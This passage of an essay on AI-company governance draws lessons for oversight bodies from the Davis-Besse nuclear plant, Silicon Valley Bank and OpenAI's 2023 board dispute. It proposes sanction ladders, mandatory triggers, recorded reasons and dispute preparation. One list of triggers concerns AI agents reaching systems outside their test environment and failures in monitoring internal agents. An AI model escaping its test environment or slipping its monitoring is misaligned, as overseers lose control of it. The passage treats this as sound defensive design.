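The managers lose 10 days if they fix the flaw before launch and 30 if the body orders a delay. They will therefore fix it if they think the chance of a delay is more than one in three, and the body may never have to order one.

The delay has to last longer than the repair. If it ended as soon as the flaw was fixed, managers who risked a delay and got one would be no worse off than managers who had fixed the flaw at the start. But if the repair takes 10 days and the delay lasts 30, the last 20 days protect nobody, and the body's members will be tempted to lift the delay early. The body's rules should therefore set a minimum length in advance.

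A very large penalty can deter even if it is unlikely. Suppose fixing a flaw would delay a release by 10 days. A chief executive who would rather accept 1,000 days of delay than lose the job should fix it if the chance of being dismissed for not doing so is just over 1%. The threat deters less if the chief executive expects the staff to get the dismissal reversed within a week, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

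Using a modest power also makes it seem normal. After OpenAI's safety committee had formally delayed two launches, a third delay would have surprised fewer people.

### Davis-Besse: an order drafted and dropped

In late 2000 and early 2001, operators of several American nuclear plants found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A crack that ran all the way round a tube could eject a control rod and let cooling water escape. In August 2001 the NRC, which regulates these plants, asked the 12 most vulnerable ones to inspect their tubes by 31 December. They had to shut down to do this. By mid-November, all except Davis-Besse in Ohio had inspected, agreed to do so or obtained a short extension. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March.

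*Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces the NRC inspector general's report on what happened next. The NRC's staff had a strong case, because cracks had been found in all six similar reactors. On 21 November they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant down, and the agency's lawyers had no objection. Six days later, an NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president to ask what the company could offer instead. It offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take some other precautions.

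On 28 November, about a dozen NRC staff met and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The official running the meeting then asked whether they expected a serious accident before 16 February. Everyone agreed that one was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

The second question was much easier for the company to win. The draft order was based on FirstEnergy's failure to show that the plant was safe, but in the second vote, anyone who favoured a shutdown had to predict an accident.

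After the plant shut down, workers found that corrosion had eaten a hole about six inches deep into the steel lid beside one of the cracked tubes. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was left to hold in the radioactive coolant. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

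The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC had a goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners, and FirstEnergy had told officials what an unplanned shutdown would cost. The inspector general also found that the staff had come to want absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the law allowed them to close one if they lacked "reasonable assurance" that it was safe.

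One senior official said the NRC tried to make sure it would win any lawsuit. Yet FirstEnergy's president had already told the head of reactor regulation that the plant would close voluntarily before the deadline if the staff remained unconvinced. He told the investigators that a phone call would be enough.

The NRC's commissioners unanimously rejected most of the report. Their formal reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), insists that safety came first and that the staff considered costs only after agreeing that a short delay was safe. It also points out that the cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted and that nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion.

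The commissioners are right that the hole does not prove the staff misjudged the cracks. But an inspection can also find problems nobody has thought of, and postponing this one left the hole undiscovered for about six more weeks. Waiting did not save FirstEnergy money either. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC records a fine of more than $5 million, the largest in the agency's history.

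### Silicon Valley Bank: many findings, little force

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's banking regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

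The Federal Reserve supervised the bank and had known about many of its weaknesses, but it acted slowly, as the *Executive Summary* of its own review describes.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Noted weak control of interest rate risk in three annual examinations, at first only in advisories and spoken remarks |
| 2021 | Told the bank to expect an informal agreement on its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it |
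| November 2021 | Issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, but kept its rating satisfactory |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued their first formal finding on interest rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had 31 findings open, about three times as many as at similar banks |

Supervisors had also spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement that would have made the bank address its main weaknesses, and they had not finished it when the bank failed. Scheduled supervision hours had fallen by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

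Investigators disagree about the cause. The Federal Reserve's review partly blamed a policy change from 2018, which led staff to collect more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's own staff wrote that review in under seven weeks, as its *Preface* (2023) acknowledges. Starling, an outside firm, blames a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making rather than deregulation in a newer review, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned Starling's independence because of its links to Randal Quarles, who had led the deregulation.

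Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) makes a different criticism, that supervisors were assertive enough but focused on the bank's procedures instead of the risks that sank it. A later count in EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) supports this: supervisors raised 54 matters with the bank but never ordered it to change its bond holdings.

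On any of these accounts, the supervisors could easily write another finding, but forcing the bank to sell bonds at a loss would have made them responsible for the result. Stronger action might not have saved the bank, but it would have given its managers a reason to deal with the problem sooner.

### A ladder of sanctions with deadlines

Giving a body mild sanctions makes its threats more believable, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of mild sanctions and kept using the mildest. Each sanction should therefore have a deadline, after which the next, harsher one follows unless a majority of the body's members votes in writing to withhold it.

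| Step | Sanction | Time before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written finding that names the fault and the executive responsible | 30 days |
| 2 | Public notice, with an explanation from that executive to the body in person | 14 days |
| 3 | Halt to the release or test concerned | 30 days |
| 4 | Ban on larger training runs and on executive bonuses | 60 days |
| 5 | Vote on removing the responsible executive or the chief executive | None |

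Under these deadlines, the bank's six findings of 2 November 2021 would have led to a halt by 16 December 2021 if it had ignored them. Some faults take months to repair properly, so the company should be able to meet the first deadline with a repair plan and temporary safeguards that the body accepts. Members also need the power to skip steps in an emergency.

Removing an executive should always require a vote. An automatic dismissal could start a fight nobody had prepared for, possibly over a missed deadline that did not matter much.

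### Mandatory triggers

A mandatory trigger is a condition fixed in advance that requires the oversight body or the company to take a specified action. The best-known example is "prompt corrective action", a rule for American banks that Congress adopted in 1991 after regulators had let failing savings banks stay open and run up larger losses.

The rule sorts banks into five groups by capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank in the "undercapitalised" group must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of assets or less, regulators must normally take it over within 90 days. They can choose another course only if they document why it would be better.

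The trigger made regulators act but often came too late. In 2011, after the 2008 financial crisis, GAO found that every bank that failed after going through the procedure for low capital still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. Falling capital is a late warning because a bank may not have to record a loss until long after the decision that caused it.

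Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had the highest available capital rating, partly because the rules let it leave $1.9 billion of unrealised losses out of its regulatory capital. But from July 2022, eight months before it collapsed, it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. A trigger based on those tests would have given supervisors much more time.

It would also have given managers a reason to cheat. The Federal Reserve found that they switched to less cautious assumptions in the withdrawal tests and responded to a breach of an interest rate limit by changing the model used to measure compliance. A company should therefore need the body's consent to change any test that can set off a trigger.

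The licence for the Davis-Besse nuclear plant also had a trigger, which required a complete shutdown within 30 hours if anyone identified a leak in the part of the reactor that held the coolant. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, itself estimated that between one and nine tubes were leaking, but nobody could confirm this without shutting the plant down to look. A better trigger would have applied when the owner could no longer show that the tubes were sound.

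An AI company's rules could use similar triggers:

- If an AI agent reaches a system outside its test environment, that family of tests stops for at least seven days.
- If monitoring of internal agents fails for more than an hour, the agents stop until it works again.
- If a required dangerous-capability test is late or incomplete, the release date moves back by the same number of days.
- If a model reaches a risk level for which the company has no written safeguards, nobody may release it until the body has approved some.

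The last of these would have held up the launch of OpenAI's Astra.

Triggers will produce false alarms. If one false alarm a month halts testing for seven days, the company loses 84 days of testing a year, and even cautious employees may start to resent the halts. A supermajority of members should be able to end a halt early if they publish their reasons. The rules should also state that dates and thresholds are binding even if they are somewhat arbitrary. At Davis-Besse, the commissioners' assistants asked why 5 January would be more dangerous than 31 December, and the staff had no good answer.

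A serious AI incident should lead to an outside review of what the oversight body knew and did. American banking law has a similar requirement. When a bank failure causes a large enough loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general must examine how the bank was supervised. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) was written to meet this requirement.

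### Reasons for doing nothing

Most overseers have to explain a decision to intervene but may not have to record a decision to wait. The NRC kept no record of who attended the meeting on 28 November or how they voted, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its written reasons for allowing the delay. The commissioners conceded that the staff should have written the reasons sooner.

An oversight body should record its reasons whenever its staff recommend a halt and the members refuse. The record should state the evidence, each member's vote, the losses a halt would cause and who would bear them. Members will find it harder to demand certainty before they act if they know that others will read the record after an accident.

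The body should publish the record within about 90 days, leaving out details that would help attackers. Publishing immediately could do harm. Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential partly because a bad report can start a run. Members might write defensively or avoid asking their staff for recommendations, so staff should be able to put a recommendation on the record without being asked.

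### Preparing for a dispute

OpenAI's directors were poorly prepared for their dispute in 2023. An oversight body can prepare for a dispute by making the same arrangements every year, whoever is in charge, and letting management know that they exist. It doesn't have to plot against a particular chief executive to do this.

| Who might resist | What they could do | What to arrange in advance |
|---|---|---|
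| Management | Lock members out, phone staff first or ignore the order | Independent access to records and staff contact lists, a law firm on call and a named interim chief executive |
| Staff | Threaten to resign | Written reasons within hours, a meeting with members and fair share terms |
| Investors | Withhold money or hire the staff | Contract terms that continue through a dispute and a prepared statement |

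The body's lawyers should owe their duties to the body alone and have draft orders ready. But good lawyers are not enough, as the NRC showed when its officials hesitated over the shutdown order its lawyers had cleared. Members should decide in advance what standard of proof they need, and have their lawyers state it at the top of every draft order.

A spokesperson matters because employees will hear someone's account of the dispute within the hour. That person should work for the body, know the case and be able to answer questions from staff and journalists. The body may have to withhold private or dangerous details, but it can still say what management decided, what the evidence showed and what would end the dispute.

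The interim chief executive should agree in writing, in advance, to serve for, say, six months, and a second person should be ready in case the first withdraws. An insider knows the company but may want the old chief executive back, as Mira Murati did. An outsider will need trusted technical managers. Either should hear and understand the body's reasons before taking over and be able to refuse, because resigning on the second day does more damage than declining the job.

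Investment contracts can prevent funding or computing power from being cut off automatically when the chief executive changes. A major investor could also promise not to recruit the company's staff as a group for 90 days. Lawyers would have to check that promise carefully, because agreements not to hire people can break competition and employment law. Individual employees must remain free to leave.

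The body should rehearse all this once a year. In a half-day exercise, members could receive a worrying test report at nine in the morning and have until one to produce a signed order, send a message to staff and call the main investors. The exercise would reveal practical problems, such as nobody having the password for the staff mailing list.

### Share terms that do not punish staff

Employees will find it easier to accept a halt if it does not reduce their savings. Suppose a worker at an unlisted company plans to sell $1 million of shares, and a halt lowers the price by 20%. The worker loses $200,000 because of a decision someone else made to protect the public.

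The company could promise to buy up to $250,000 of shares from each employee at the price before the halt. If the price then fell 20%, it would overpay by up to $50,000 per employee, or $250 million if 5,000 employees all sold the maximum. It would need $1.25 billion in cash for those purchases, so it should set the money aside in advance. At a listed company, a capped cash payment could compensate employees instead, although it would be harder to tell how much of a price fall the halt had caused.

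Executives should not get this protection, because they can avoid most halts by obeying the rules. No one should end up richer because of a halt, or staff would have a reason to ask for one. Cheaper changes would also help, such as extending share options that would otherwise expire during a halt and no longer tying bonuses to launch dates. Silicon Valley Bank tied its senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

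These terms might not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, but they would make it easier to tell whether employees oppose a decision because they think it is wrong or because it would cost them money.

### A formal voice for employees

Staff can decide a dispute even without a formal role in it, so it is sensible to hear from them before they write a mass resignation letter. Ferreras would go much further than consultation. Her proposed workers' chamber would have a veto and would choose the company's top managers jointly with a chamber elected by investors. She contrasts this with large German companies, where workers can elect half of the supervisory board but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the deciding vote.

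A workers' chamber of this kind could protect an oversight body from investors, but it could also help a popular chief executive resist that body. If dismissing the chief executive had required such a chamber's consent, OpenAI's staff could have blocked the board from removing Sam Altman in 2023 without threatening to leave.

A safer design would let employees add caution but not remove it. An elected staff panel could be allowed to demand a review of any launch and to veto ending a halt early. It could not prevent a halt or shorten the halt's minimum length. The panel could still abuse its veto, for example by prolonging a halt to win a pay dispute, so the veto should expire after perhaps 14 days unless the oversight body agrees with it.

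The panel should also receive the body's reasons in confidence as soon as a halt or dismissal takes effect, and question its members the same day. The panel might conclude that the body is wrong and tell the staff. The members would learn within hours how much support they had, while they could still correct a mistake or publish more of their evidence.
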